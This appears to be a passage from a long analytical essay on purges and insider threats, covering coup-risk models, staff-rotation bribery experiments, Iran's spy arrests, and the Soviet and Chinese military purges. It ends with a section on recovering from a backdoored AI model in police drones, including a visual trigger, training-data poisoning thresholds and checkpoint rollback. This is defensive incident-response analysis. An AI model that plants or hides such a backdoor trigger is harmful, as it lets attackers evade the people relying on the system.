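c = p₂ ÷ p₁ − 1

If a coup would have a 10% chance of succeeding today but a 30% chance next year, the ruler can purge officers until next year's chance is also down to 10%. If the chance is 30% today and will fall to 10% without a purge, any purge is too large, because the officers have a reason to strike now even if he removes nobody.

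To test this, Sudduth used news reports to identify military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Sudduth counted a purge when a leader dismissed, demoted or replaced officers, or the civilians in charge of them, because they were popular rivals, opposed his policies, or were suspected plotters. These purges can be much smaller than the mass removals discussed above. They occurred in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years, or 10%.

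On this theory, a good time for a leader to purge is just after taking power in a coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support him, so few others will risk challenging him for a while. Consistent with this, leaders who had taken power in a coup were less likely than others to lose it in another coup for about the first three years, and more likely to purge for about the first six. Leaders who had come to power in other ways were least likely to purge at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

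Sudduth excluded officers who had fought the new leader during the coup, so the finding doesn't just reflect victors punishing the losers. Leaders also tended to remove higher-ranking officers when the risk of a coup was unusually low for their country.

The main weakness of Sudduth's study is that nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth had to estimate it from factors such as the leader's time in office, the military budget and the state of the economy. The data also omit North Korea and several other countries for lack of information, and purges may be especially common or well hidden in some of them.

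Still, the results suggest that a purge is not a reliable measure of the danger a ruler faces. A ruler who removes many officers may simply be secure enough to do it. Javier Marcano Tábata's dismissal in Caracas fits this pattern, since he had just lost his patron, Nicolás Maduro. A ruler who does face a coup may have to leave suspects at their posts, quietly limit their access to troops and weapons, and move against them later.

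Sudduth doesn't consider that a foreign service has a reason to use its agents at once if it learns that the state is about to arrest them. A planned purge of the president's guard could therefore bring forward the assassination it was meant to prevent.

### What rotation does to bribery

Rotation avoids much of this danger because a routine transfer doesn't accuse anyone. The best-known evidence that it works is a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn, which Abbink described in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. The German government had recently decided to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption, and Abbink wanted to know whether this was worth the expense.

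Students played either firms or public officials. In each round, a firm could offer its official up to 9 talers, an invented currency, and an official who accepted received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the other 16 players in the room 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be thrown out of the game and lose everything they had earned.

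An official who had accepted the bribe therefore lost 6 talers by returning the favour, and her selfish reason to do so was that the same firm might bribe her again. To test this, Abbink gave 54 students a random partner in each of 30 rounds and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together throughout.

| | Same partner | New partner each round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
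| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 | −44% |
| Rounds in which the official chose the corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

Firms offered less, and officials who received an offer were less likely to do the firm a favour in return. These effects are large for a change that did not alter the penalties.

Later experiments broadly agree about how rotation affects officials but not about how it affects firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that when rotation paired officials with strangers, bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials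 accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions.

The effects of rotation are harder to measure outside the laboratory. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that customs services, police forces and procurement offices all use rotation, and members of the World Customs Organization endorsed it in 2003. This shows that managers believe in it, but Abbink explains why it is difficult to check whether they are right. Nobody can measure bribery reliably before and after a reform, and governments tend to introduce reforms after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful. The experiment also leaves out the cost of retraining people and the drawbacks of putting them in unfamiliar jobs.

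Rotation may do little about spies, even if it works as well against bribery in a police force as it did in Bonn. It reduces bribery by separating officials from the people who bribe them. A border guard who takes money from local smugglers loses them when he moves to another crossing, but a foreign intelligence service can keep in touch with its agent wherever he goes, and may benefit if he gets a better post. A transfer also doesn't end the threat to a man who spies because his handlers threaten his family, or remove the motive of one who spies out of conviction rather than for bribes.

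Rotation could still make such people harder to use if postings were unpredictable. Suppose the president's guard has 120 members, three of them traitors, and a computer picks four at random each evening to hold the gate. At least one traitor will be on duty there about one night in ten. If opening the gate takes two people, the traitors could do it only about one night in 400. The foreign service can wait for such a night, but it can't easily plan an attack around it, especially if the guards learn their postings only an hour beforehand.

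### Iran after the June 2025 war

Iran recently made arrests on a very large scale to try this approach. Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025 and killed senior figures one after another in targeted strikes over the next twelve days. Iranian officials blamed spies, as they had after the Haniyeh bombing in 2024.

The police later said that they had detained 21,000 suspects during the war. Guilbert (2025) reports in Euronews that they suspected 261 of them of espionage and 172 of illegal filming. According to PBS's *Iran detained 21,000 people during June war with Israel*, the police spokesman did not say what charges the suspects might face, so more than 20,000 of the arrests have no public explanation. The total is also in doubt, because the judiciary had put it closer to 2,000, according to Iran International's *Iran police say 21,000 arrested after public tip-offs during 12-day war*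 (2025).

The police credited tip-offs from the public and cited 7,850 calls to an emergency line, which would mean nearly three arrests per call. A neighbour may well notice someone filming a missile site from a roof, but is much less likely to notice that an officer in the Revolutionary Guards is reporting where his commanders sleep. Some of the accusations also had little to do with spying. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Intensifies Repression Under Pretext of War* lists charges such as "disturbing public mental peace" and media support for Israel.

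It is easier to confirm that Iran executed people for spying than that they were guilty. Al Jazeera counted seven men executed for spying for Israel between the end of June and August 2025, and the hangings continued into 2026. Ynet's *Iran executes 2 men accused of spying for Mossad* (2026) covers the cases of Omid Behzad and Pouria Safoot. The authorities said that Behzad had found military and police sites on Google Maps and sent their coordinates to Mossad, and that Safoot had sent locations to a foreign television network. Ynet notes that nobody can independently verify how Iran obtains the confessions it publishes.

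In September 2026 Iran hanged Hossein Pedaran. Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026) reports the judiciary's claim that he had identified missile sites in Isfahan province that Israel then bombed. *Iran Executes Man Accused Of Sharing Missile Site Information With Israel's Mossad* (Mehta, 2026) says the authorities disclosed no details of his arrest or trial. Neither Ynet nor Xinhua says that any of these three men held a post in the security services. If the accusations are true, Iran caught people who helped Israel find targets, but these cases aren't evidence that it had removed turned people from its own security services.

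#### The strike of February 2026

Eight months after the mass arrests, on 28 February 2026, an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his compound in Tehran. The head of the Revolutionary Guards, the defence minister and other senior officials also died. *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would be at a meeting there that morning. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the attackers changed their timing at the last minute because of intelligence about the meeting.

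So the arrests had not stopped the most important information from getting out. American and Israeli intelligence on Iran's leaders may even have improved. Ukrainska Pravda's *Khamenei assassination* (2026), relaying the New York Times, says the two countries had developed deep knowledge of the leadership, especially after the June war. It also says the leaders failed to take adequate precautions when their enemies were plainly preparing to attack.

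But the strike doesn't prove that traitors remained in the guard. Williams also cites a Financial Times report that Israel had hacked Tehran's road cameras years earlier and used them to identify guards and learn their routines. Al Majalla's *Israel’s long penetration war pays off* credits patient recruitment as well as hacked cameras, and says that somebody had disabled phone masts near the compound to block warnings. Either a human source or an intercepted message could have given away the meeting. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, and Iran may not know either.

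Iranian officials have since suggested that the problem remains. In July 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the enemy's knowledge of the meeting pointed to a security breach that might still be open. *IRGC Commander Admits Deep Infiltration Across Iran’s Regime* (Hamidi, 2026), published by an opposition outlet, quotes Mohammad-Jafar Asadi, a senior commander in the Revolutionary Guards, as saying in November that there was infiltration in the Guards, the Intelligence Ministry and the state broadcaster.

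These admissions are worth taking seriously because they are surprising coming from insiders, but they are still claims. Asadi gave no names that anyone could check, and a commander whose colleagues have been killed may prefer to blame traitors rather than poor security. Officials also continue to announce successes. PressTV's *Iran captures 21 mercenaries linked to Israeli regime in Kerman Province* (2026) reports more arrests in August 2026, again on the Intelligence Ministry's word.

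*The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* (Malekafzali, 2026) describes how Mossad, despite its penetration of Iran, tried and failed to start a popular uprising. That failure is weak evidence about whether Iran removed the spies, because finding out where a leader is meeting takes far fewer agents than bringing down his government.

Some of Iran's turned enforcers may have been machines. Gooya News' *اذعان یک فرمانده سپاه به نفوذ در نهادهای امنیتی* (2026), a Persian-language report, cites a Financial Times source who said that the state had installed new cameras to watch protesters in the winter of 2025–26. The source said Israel then used those cameras to find members of the Basij, a pro-government militia, at their checkpoints. Asadi himself said that outsiders controlled some of the country's surveillance systems and hardware. If so, arresting every spy in the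 Revolutionary Guards would not have stopped Israel from watching the checkpoints.

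## What purges cost in capability

A purge can leave a service weaker even if it removes every traitor, because it also removes loyal people and puts others into jobs they don't know. The CIA's mole hunt of the 1960s slowed its work for several years. The Soviet Union in the 1930s and China in the 2020s removed far more people, many of them top military commanders, and neither government has shown that an enemy had recruited the people it removed.

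### Five kinds of cost

If the president's security service dismisses the colonel and all twelve officers he promoted, it loses the skill of the ten who were loyal and has thirteen posts to fill. The replacements will probably have less experience than the job normally requires, and won't know the drivers and police officers their predecessors worked with. Everyone left in the guard has learned that knowing the wrong person can end a career, so they may stop acting without orders.

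| Cost | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | Compare the past results of the people removed with those of people who stayed |
| Vacant posts | Count the posts with no permanent holder, and the months each stays that way |
| Hasty promotion | Compare the new holders' training and time in their last grade with their predecessors' |
| Fear of initiative | Count how often officers refer a decision upwards that they used to make themselves |
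| Broken working ties | Count the commanders and deputies who have worked together for at least a year |

Vacancies are the easiest effect of a purge to count, but the count can mislead. A service can fill a post in a day by hastily promoting the deputy, but that opens a vacancy one level down. An army that removes one corps commander and fills each gap from below soon has newcomers commanding a corps, a division, a brigade and a regiment.

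### The Red Army purge of 1937–38

On 11 June 1937 a closed military court in Moscow convicted eight senior commanders of plotting with Nazi Germany to overthrow the Soviet government. The best known was Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the five marshals of the Red Army (the Soviet army) and its leading strategist. All eight were dead by the next day. The case rested on forced confessions, and there is blood on the transcript of Tukhachevsky's confession. A Soviet court cleared the eight men in 1957, after Stalin's death.

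Stalin may have believed in the plot, though it did not exist. Whitewood's *The Red Army and the Terror* (2012) argues that he purged the army reluctantly and from a position of weakness, because he thought foreign agents had infiltrated it. Soviet leaders had worried about infiltration since 1918, when the new army had to employ officers who had served the tsar. In 1930 the political police claimed to have uncovered a huge conspiracy among those officers, nearly all of it invented. Nikolai Yezhov, who took over the secret police (the NKVD) in September 1936, inherited thick files on senior commanders and used them to build a case that army officers were working with foreign spies.

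Whitewood's best evidence that Stalin sincerely feared infiltration is the timing of the purge. War was approaching and defence spending was rising fast, so it was a terrible time to weaken the army if Stalin only wanted more power. He also hesitated. He first transferred most of the accused commanders to other posts, and approved their arrests only when Yezhov produced more "evidence". A cynical ruler might also move his rivals away from their troops before arresting them, so this doesn't settle what Stalin thought. But it is at least plausible that the purge began as a sincere response to infiltration. According to Whitewood, there were some real spies in the Red Army, though far fewer than its leaders imagined.

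The purge grew quickly because Stalin asked the whole army to report suspects. At a meeting in early June 1937 he complained that the ranks were sending too few warnings, and said that a report would be useful even if only 5% of it was true. The police arrested 980 senior officers in the nine days after the trial. By August the army had discharged about 10,000 people, and the head of its political directorate was still warning that the remaining enemies were "well-masked".

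Much of the purge happened outside Moscow's control. The historian Roger Reese writes in an article for HistoryNet (2014) that the defence commissariat gave regional commands a lot of freedom. From October 1937 they could expel suspects from the Communist Party without asking Moscow, and immediately dismiss the expelled officers. In 1938 orders went out to discharge officers of German, Polish, Latvian and several other backgrounds, and more than 11,000 lost their posts as a result.

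The leadership began to restrain the purge in early 1938. That March the army's personnel chief reported that most of the discharges he had examined lacked sufficient grounds. In November the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the army had removed more than 40,000 people and that its ranks were now strong and loyal. He had no independent way to check this, and the army had not yet fought a major war under its new commanders.

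### Who was removed

Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, traced what happened to the 1,844 officers who held a general's rank or its equivalent at the end of 1936. They count an officer as repressed if a court sentenced him to death or to a prison camp, or if he died in custody before sentencing. By that definition, the state repressed 971 of them, or 53%, and executed at least 780.

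| Rank, including equivalents | Officers in 1936 | Repressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Army commander | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 86% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 60% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 46% |

These shares may be slightly low, because the fate of 127 of the officers is unknown. The police also arrested and released at least 117 others, at least 95 of whom returned to service.

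Zakharov and Sonin then estimated how each characteristic affected an officer's risk with the others held equal. Ethnic Latvians had a 90% chance of repression, compared with 53% for ethnic Russians. An official visit to Germany before 1934 raised an officer's risk by about 13 percentage points. Service in the First Cavalry Army, a civil war force whose leading veterans were close to Stalin, lowered it by about 12 points.

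#### Connections

Having worked for a supposed traitor had surprisingly little effect on a general's chance of being arrested. Zakharov and Sonin use this finding to test whether Stalin was pursuing a particular conspiracy. In their model, a coup spreads along the links in a network of generals. If the ruler has identified one plotter, he does best to remove the people linked to that plotter. If he has no leads, he does better to spread his arrests evenly, which breaks the network into groups too small to seize power.

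Researchers matched 6,749 pairs of officers and immediate superiors from service records. If the police had been following links between officers, an officer's fate should have closely matched those of his commanders and subordinates. The match never rose above 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). People who had served under Tukhachevsky or his fellow defendants were at slightly higher risk in the spring of 1937, but not afterwards. The arrest of any past or present commander raised an officer's risk of arrest on a given day by about 28%, a modest effect compared with that of being Latvian or having a high rank.

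Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive, and that Stalin was not responding to a plot he thought was imminent. Their results are evidence against the idea that he was hunting a single ring around Tukhachevsky. They are more compatible with Whitewood's account, in which the leaders saw spies throughout the army. Someone who believed that might arrest people for their nationality or their trips abroad rather than for whom they had served under. Prisoners under torture may also name almost anyone, which would spread the arrests beyond any one group whatever Stalin believed.

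#### Ability

The purge's effect on the army's performance depended partly on whether the police took its best officers or its worst. Zakharov and Sonin think the police took the best, mainly because younger officers were more likely to be repressed. Other things being equal, a 40-year-old had a 66% chance of repression, compared with 38% for a 60-year-old. If armies promote partly on merit, the younger of two officers with the same rank is probably more able, since he reached it faster.

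They support this with the records of 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941. A general ten years younger than another of the same rank was about 18 percentage points more likely to be promoted during the war. So the wartime army preferred to promote officers who were young for their rank, the same kind the police had preferred to arrest.

Age is still a rough measure of ability. Stalin may have thought younger men more likely to rebel, as Zakharov and Sonin acknowledge, and armies may promote younger generals because they have more years left to serve. More direct signs of ability give weaker results. Officers who had won the Order of the Red Banner, then the main award for bravery, were no more likely to be victims than other officers, and those with higher military education were perhaps slightly more likely.

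Reese doubts that the purge singled out the best officers, and asks why anyone would target them. Zakharov and Sonin's answer is that a capable general is more dangerous to a dictator. Reese also points out that Georgy Zhukov, Ivan Konev and other successful wartime commanders survived the purge, but this shows only that the police didn't take every good officer.

### Half the officer corps, or an eighth

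Historians used to estimate that the purge claimed as many as 50,000 of about 100,000 officers. Using archives that opened later, Reese puts the share at no more than 12.5%. The estimates differ partly because many officers came back. Whitewood cites a count of 34,301 leaders discharged from the army, navy and air force between 1937 and May 1940, of whom 11,596 were later reinstated, for a net loss of 22,705.

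The rest of the difference comes mostly from the figure used for the size of the officer corps. In a corps of 100,000, 34,301 discharges would be about a third. But by January 1939 the corps had 240,000 members, and the net loss was less than a tenth of that. The smaller share sounds reassuring only because the army had been commissioning new lieutenants so fast. *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (2009) notes in its summary that the newcomers replaced the purged officers in number but not in experience.

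They also didn't replace them fast enough. Reese gives these figures for the army's shortage of officers:

| Date | Officers short |
|---|---|
| Before May 1937 | 10,000 |
| January 1938 | 39,100 |
| End of 1938 | 73,000 |
| March 1940 | 125,000 |
| June 1941 | 67,000 |

The purge could explain about half of the first increase, since the army discharged 15,426 officers in the last seven months of 1937. After that, expansion was the bigger cause. New infantry divisions needed another 33,000 officers in 1938, and the plans for 1939 required 198,000 more. The army grew from 1.3 million people in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941, so it would have been short of officers even without the purge.

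The army cut training to fill the gaps. Young officers had typically spent four years at a military school, but about half of the 158,147 officers the army commissioned in 1938 and 1939 had trained for six months or less. By June 1941, half of all its officers had served for two years or less, and some lieutenants aged 19 were commanding companies or even battalions.

The purge did much more of the damage among senior officers. In two years it removed 1,336 officers with the rank of colonel or above, along with 1,385 political officers of similar rank. Six months of training may produce a barely competent lieutenant, but nobody can learn to command a corps that quickly. An overall loss of 12.5% is therefore consistent with severe damage to the high command, where most corps commanders were dead or in prison.

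The purge of the Red Army probably broke up fewer close working partnerships than one might expect, because officers changed posts so often that many commanders would soon have had new subordinates anyway. In Zakharov and Sonin's service records, half of all pairings between an officer and his superior ended within ten months, and only 14% lasted more than two years.

### Finland and the German invasion

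The purged army's record in battle was mixed. In August 1939 it defeated the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border. That winter it took more than three months to force terms on Finland, a country of under four million people, and suffered enormous casualties. Officers fresh from the shortened courses commanded many of the platoons and companies in both campaigns. The Germans invaded in 1941 and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground in the first week. That year they also captured or killed millions of people and came within 12 miles of the Kremlin.

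After Stalin died, the army quickly blamed these defeats on his purge. Reese suspects this was partly an excuse. The Red Army had long suffered from poor discipline, heavy drinking, weapon shortages and neglect of training, and many of its senior officers had little formal military education even before 1937. He thinks the speed of the German attack did the most harm, though he also says the purge and the expansion together crippled the army's leadership. The French army, which had not purged its officers, collapsed within six weeks in 1940.

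To isolate the purge's effect, a historian would need to know how the same army would have fought without it. One way to estimate this is to compare divisions that lost different numbers of officers:

effect of heavier losses = change in performance of heavily purged divisions − change in performance of lightly purged divisions

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the divisions equally, such as a shortage of boots. Officer losses varied enough across divisions to try this. In the military district covering the Caucasus, seven divisions lost between 14% and 26.5% of their officers.

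But comparing heavily purged divisions with lightly purged ones would probably understate the damage. Even the least affected division lost one officer in seven, and fear spread beyond the divisions with the most arrests. The typical senior officer also changed jobs every eleven months, so by 1941 experienced survivors and novices had spread across many units. If the police concentrated on divisions that were already badly run, however, the comparison could overstate the damage, because those divisions might have fought poorly anyway.

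It is therefore reasonable to say the purge left the army worse led in 1941, but there is no good basis for saying how much it contributed to the defeats. Zakharov and Sonin describe the link they draw between the purge and the defeats as correlational.

### Obedience and initiative

Fear can also change how the survivors work. In April 1937 Boris Gorbachev, the commander of the Urals military district, reported that after the arrests of three senior officers, his staff were afraid of being held responsible for what was going wrong. He said they made a lot of noise about looking for sabotage and tried to protect themselves against blame for mistakes, some of them imaginary. The police arrested Gorbachev the next month.

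The purge also damaged soldiers' trust in their leaders. An army with capable officers in every post can still perform badly if its troops suspect those officers of being spies. After the June trial, soldiers in the Moscow district said they could no longer believe anyone in the leadership. Stalin asked a political officer whether soldiers were losing respect for commanders whom Moscow might send one day and arrest the next.

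These are anecdotes, and the people reporting to Moscow had their own reasons for blaming panic. The best statistical evidence on fear is in *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022), which studies the repression of civilians rather than the purge of officers. It reconstructs the wartime records of more than 11 million Soviet soldiers and counts the prewar political arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace.

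Places with many arrests differed from places with few, so they made two kinds of comparison. One was between soldiers born in the same square of land, 25 kilometres on each side. The other was between soldiers born on opposite sides of a regional border, where one region's security chiefs had arrested far more people than their neighbours. This table gives the estimated effect of going from no arrests near a soldier's birthplace to 32:

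| What happened to the soldier | Average for all soldiers | Effect, same square | Effect, across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury in action | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Went missing, surrendered, deserted or faced punishment | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
| Won a medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Soldiers from places with more repression were more likely to fight until they died and less likely to win a medal. They also seem to have been slightly less likely to run away, though the evidence for that is weaker.

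Rozenas and colleagues explain this with a model in which repression makes a soldier less willing to fight for the state but more afraid to disobey it. He chooses the level of effort, a, that minimises:

(a − (w − αr))² + δr(A − a)²

Here w is the effort he would make voluntarily, r is the repression he has seen, α is how much that repression alienates him, δ is how much it frightens him, and A is the effort his commander orders. The second part, the fear of punishment, applies only if he does less than ordered.

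Repression pushes soldiers' effort towards the level they are ordered to make. Suppose that level is 10, and r, α and δ all equal 1. A reluctant soldier who would make an effort of 4 without repression makes 6.5 with it, because he is afraid of punishment. A keen soldier who would make 14 without repression makes 13 with it, because he likes the state less and was never at risk of punishment.

Another explanation is that the state treated these soldiers differently. Commanders might have sent them to more dangerous places or refused them medals they deserved. Rozenas and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because unit commanders' files didn't show how many of a soldier's neighbours the police had arrested, and the pattern also appears among soldiers who served together.

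Applying this to a purge of officers is an extrapolation. A general who has seen his colleagues shot has more direct reasons to be afraid than a private whose neighbours disappeared, and an army needs more initiative from its generals. If the effect is similar, a purge could make a service more obedient and less useful in an emergency. A guard officer who sees an open gate at night might leave it open and wait for orders, in case closing it turned out to be wrong.

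### China's purge since 2022

China's current purge lets researchers observe some of these costs as they arise, although the government releases little information. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, compiled a database of senior officers for CSIS, a Washington think tank. By February 2026 they had counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. They listed another 65 as missing or potentially purged because those officers had been absent from meetings they should have attended.

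The 101 cases affected about 52% of the 176 most senior posts. Some of these posts had lost several holders and others had new ones, so the figure is not the share of posts left empty. Some of the missing may also return. One theatre commander (the head of a regional command) disappeared, probably under investigation, and later reappeared.

The most senior victim was Zhang Youxia, China's top general and vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces under President Xi Jinping. On 21 September 2026 the Communist Party's leadership expelled him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official statement accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes for promotions. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption*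 (2026) reports that their cases have gone to military prosecutors.

The statement contains no charge of spying. An earlier allegation was that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the CIA, but Thomas Christensen calls it "likely specious" in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. He notes that accusing a respected commander of treason is a convenient way to stop other officers from complaining about his removal. This purge is therefore evidence about how removing generals affects military capability, not about whether a state can find generals recruited by an enemy.

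#### Replacing the generals

Lin and colleagues examined 52 key posts in February and found that only 11 had a permanent holder. Acting officers filled 23, 12 appeared to be vacant, and the status of the other six was unknown. By August newly promoted generals had taken over important commands, but many other senior roles still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In September five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission were still empty. James Char, a security scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), doesn't expect Xi to fill them until the party congress in late 2027.

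Taylor Fravel explains in the CSIS collection why replacement is slow. An officer normally spends three to five years in a grade before moving up. Below the commission there are 25 posts at theatre commander grade and 145 at deputy grade. Only deputy-grade officers can fill the 25 higher posts, and 56 officers of deputy grade have been dismissed or have disappeared.

If all 25 senior posts fell vacant at once, China would have to fill them from the 89 deputies who remained. It would then need new people for 81 of the 145 deputy posts. Anyone who became a deputy in 2026 would not normally be ready for a senior command until at least 2029. Xi can promote people faster, as Stalin did, but they would have less experience.

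Promotions cannot replace some kinds of experience. Zhang had fought in China's last full-scale war, against Vietnam in 1979, and the two generals most often mentioned as candidates for the commission joined the army after it.

#### Has readiness suffered?

The clearest signs of harm are in large exercises. In 2024 China held two big exercises around Taiwan, and began each within four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025, after it had removed several commanders in the region facing Taiwan, it took 19 days to begin a similar exercise in April and 12 days in December. The April exercise looked hastily organised, and the command didn't announce the exercise's name until the second day. Joint exercises with Russia also fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and the number involving several branches of the armed forces fell from four to none.

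Bonny Lin concedes that China may have delayed the Taiwan exercises for political reasons. She also notes that the December exercise went better after the region got a permanent commander, but he had been in the job for only a week. Most of the planning must have happened before he started, which suggests that acting officers can manage more than the April exercise implied.

Routine work has held up well. China's military activity around Taiwan reached record levels in 2025. Suyash Desai found that the number of exercises near the Indian border had stayed roughly constant, even though the state had removed six senior officers there in two years. He takes this as a sign that the institution is stronger than the people running it, but warns that the number of exercises is a poor measure of their quality. Frightened commanders may stick to scripted exercises or train harder to prove their loyalty.

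China's government says the purge has already made the army more effective, and Xinhua repeats the claim without evidence. Joel Wuthnow argues more cautiously that it could do so later. Xi can now promote younger officers who are better educated and more familiar with technology, and they will inherit the weapons their predecessors bought. Wuthnow expects disruption first, but notes that the army emerged stronger from its reorganisation in 2015 and 2016.

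This is more plausible for a corrupt army than for an honest one. If officers have been buying their promotions, removing them may take away less skill than their ranks suggest, and it opens their posts to people who couldn't or wouldn't pay. Corruption can also damage equipment. Lin and colleagues link the heavy loss of officers in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, to an investigation of its procurement going back to 2015. But the benefit depends on choosing the next generals differently. Xi had promoted at least 29 of the generals who have since been purged or gone missing, so his record of picking reliable people is poor.

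Both views could be right, since one is mostly about the next few years and the other about the 2030s. Christensen suggests that some of the generals may have been purged because they doubted that the army could be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027. If so, their successors have a strong incentive to send Xi only good news, and he may have trouble finding out which view is right.

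## Rolling back a model and reimaging its devices

A police force that withdraws a compromised model may have a replacement within days, because it can restore an earlier version from an archive, while an army that has purged its generals may wait years for good replacements. Restoring the earlier version works only if both it and the machines that run it are clean.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out the advice of NIST, the US standards agency, on responding to computer attacks. They note that organisations once recovered within a day or two but now often need weeks or months. Two later documents deal with AI: CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition, and NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft. None of the three was written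 for police drones. Applied to the border police, whose 600 drones ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof, their advice comes to roughly this:

1. Stop the drones, or restrict what they can do.
2. Save the evidence.
3. Choose an earlier version of the model.
4. Check that version's signature.
5. Install it on wiped drones.
6. Replace every password and key.
7. Close the route by which the attacker got in.

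The police have to finish the last two steps before the drones go back on patrol, or the attacker can simply do it again.

### Stopping the fleet and saving the evidence

Grounding every drone is safest, but it leaves the border unwatched. NIST's draft suggests milder measures, such as cutting a model's access to data, tools and networks, or taking away its autonomy. The drones could keep filming while officers decided which vehicles to stop. Officers would spot the vehicles with painted roofs only if they watched the full video, since the altered model would leave those vehicles out of any list it gave them.

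The police could also change nothing for a week, hide lookouts along the road and follow every vehicle with a painted roof. They might learn who had paid for the backdoor. Nelson and colleagues discuss a similar tactic, in which defenders steer an intruder into an isolated system and watch him, but warn that the delay can be dangerous because he may break into something else meanwhile. A security service takes a similar risk when it leaves a known spy at his post.

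Wiping the drones destroys evidence, so the police should first copy the altered model, the update server's logs and any stored images. Some evidence exists only in a device's working memory and disappears when the power goes off. This is why *ED 25-03*, a September 2025 emergency directive on hacked firewalls from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told government agencies to disconnect a compromised device from the network but leave it switched on. The police could keep just five of the 600 drones running for investigators and start work on the others.

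### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose the supplier saves a checkpoint at the end of every month, and the police discover the backdoor at the end of month 12. Investigators work out that it entered the model in month 5, 6, 7 or 8, and that each of these months is equally likely.

| Checkpoint restored | Months of improvement lost | Chance that it is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 8 | 0% |
| Month 5 | 7 | 25% |
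| Month 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Month 7 | 5 | 75% |
| Month 8 | 4 | 100% |

The month-4 checkpoint is clean but old. The month-6 checkpoint saves two months of improvement at a one-in-two risk of putting the backdoor back on every drone. To compare them, the police need to put both kinds of loss into the same units:

expected cost = months of improvement lost + (chance of compromise × C)

Here C is the harm from running a compromised model, measured in months of improvement. Rolling back to month 4 loses 8 months, while rolling back to month 6 has an expected loss of 6 + C/2, which is smaller only if C is less than 4. But if C is that small, the police would do better to keep their current model, which loses only C. So on these figures, if the backdoor is harmful enough to justify a rollback, the police should go back to month 4 rather than gamble on month 6.

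A good test can reduce this loss. The police know about the painted roofs, so they can show the month-6 checkpoint pictures of vehicles that have them. If it ignores those vehicles, they test month 5 next, and if it reports them, they test month 7. Two tests are enough to identify the month the backdoor entered, and the police can then restore the checkpoint before it. On average they would lose six and a half months of improvement instead of eight.

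If they don't know the trigger, they have to rely on a weaker check. Suppose a scanner catches 80% of compromised checkpoints and never flags a clean one. If the month-6 checkpoint passes, the chance that it is compromised falls from one in two to one in six, and month 6 is better than month 4 as long as C is below 12. I would still choose month 4, because a border that an enemy can cross whenever he likes seems worse than losing a year of improvement.

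All of this assumes that the investigators' dates are correct. They may have worked from logs that the attacker could edit, and a test with painted roofs would not reveal a second backdoor with a different trigger. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking any backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it, even if everyone believes it is clean.

Rolling back a model may not be enough if its training data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. A checkpoint that had trained on only 100 of them might therefore pass every test, then acquire the backdoor when the developer resumed training on the same data. NIST suggests that organisations may need to restore earlier versions of their datasets as well as their models.

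The supplier must also have kept the old checkpoints. If it deleted everything more than six months old, nothing from before month 6 would survive, and the police would have no version they could be sure of. Keeping more checkpoints helps only up to a point. If a secret loyalty lasted nine years, as Aldrich Ames's spying did, the last clean model would be so outdated that restoring it would hardly be better than starting again.

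### Installing the clean version

The police should check the month-4 file's signature before they install it. In November 2025 CoSAI released a framework for signing models alongside its incident-response framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't prove that the model is clean. If the engineer who swapped the drones' file could also use the supplier's signing key, he could have replaced the month-4 checkpoint in the archive and signed the replacement. The police would be safer if they had written down the file's hash in month 4 and kept it somewhere he couldn't reach.

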